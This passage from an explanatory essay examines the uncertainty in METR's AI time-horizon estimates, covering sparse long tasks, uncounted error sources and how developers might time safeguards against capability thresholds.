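Too few of the tasks are long enough to measure that rate well. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With one pass-or-fail result from each of 19 tasks, the margin of error on a 50% success rate would be about 22 percentage points, enough to change the horizon by a factor of four or five. The lower end of the actual interval is closer to the estimate than the upper end because there are many more short tasks. If a model solved every task, the data would give no upper limit on its horizon.

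Adding long tasks to the test set helps narrow the intervals around time-horizon estimates. On an older task set, *How to game the METR plot* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more long tasks, which reduced the upper end from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times.

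In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To a developer, this notice means that the method's assumptions have failed, like a filter's warning that its position estimate is not valid.

METR has since introduced longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

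The most important remaining abilities are hard to score automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. METR calculates it as if the curve's shape and the human times were correct. METR estimated how much each of these matters for the strongest models it had tested by March 2026.

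| Source of uncertainty | In the interval? | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the curve | No | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in human times | No | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours. A few failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve fall more gradually, which moved the 50% success point towards longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and moved that point back towards shorter tasks.

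METR found that most reasonable changes, taken one at a time, kept the estimate inside the interval, but two together can move it to the interval's lower end, 5.3 hours. Using only the unpublished tasks and correcting for errors in the human times gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. METR warns that the correction for human times is very uncertain, but the result still suggests that the 12-hour estimate was more likely too high than too low.

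ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would instead raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Including random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these analyses. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out in their ratios, so METR's figures are better evidence about the pace of progress than about any one model's ability.

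Even the pace depends on treating equal ratios of human time as equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and found that difficulty for AI models hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also scored better on results not used to fit them.

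No interval for these tasks can show how well a model does other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities. An official who wants to know whether a model can replace a researcher needs this kind of test as well as a time horizon.

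A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard for judging danger. If one success in ten is enough to do serious harm, an official needs the 10% horizon, which the fitted curve puts at about 480 hours for Opus 4.6. But no task in the set took longer than 30 hours, so that figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

### Acting on a wide interval

These estimates already influence people who assess AI risks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of AI capabilities and risks. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra had used the result for Opus 4.6 to raise that guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure a horizon that long. Cotra quoted the interval but did not take the 12-hour figure literally,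 and relied partly on the number of long tasks solved.

The interval can also disappear when others repeat a figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Newsroom America mentioned only the factor of two. Someone who saw only that figure, and was preparing a safeguard that would have been due in 12 months at the old pace, would plan for six months, although the interval allows for anything from four to nine.

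Outsiders also can't fully check this interval. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Developers who set a capability threshold for stronger safeguards have to decide which part of the interval to compare with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 40-hour horizon, the latest model has the same estimate and interval as Opus 4.6, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

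| The developer acts when 40 hours is reached by | Time until action |
|---|---|
| The upper end (now 66 hours) | None |
| The central estimate (now 12 hours) | 6 months |
| The lower end (now 5.3 hours) | 10 months |

If the central estimate is right, acting on the upper end puts the safeguards in place six months early, and waiting for the lower end puts them in place more than four months late. If the true horizon is already 66 hours, waiting for the lower end makes them 13 months late.

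The developer can use the newsvendor rule to choose between these. If each month of delay does three times as much harm as a month of unnecessary safeguards, the developer should use the 75th percentile. If the interval is treated as a rough forecast, the 75th percentile is about 22 hours now, so the safeguards should start in about three months. If delay is 39 times as harmful, the developer should use the upper end of the interval and start the safeguards now. These dates would need further adjustment for the errors that the interval leaves out.

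Better measurement would make either mistake less harmful, as more tracking does for satellites. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. That is probably much less than the cost of delaying a leading model by six months. But at the current pace, the longest horizon would grow from 27 to 32 hours in about a month, so evaluators would have to start on much longer tasks before finishing these.
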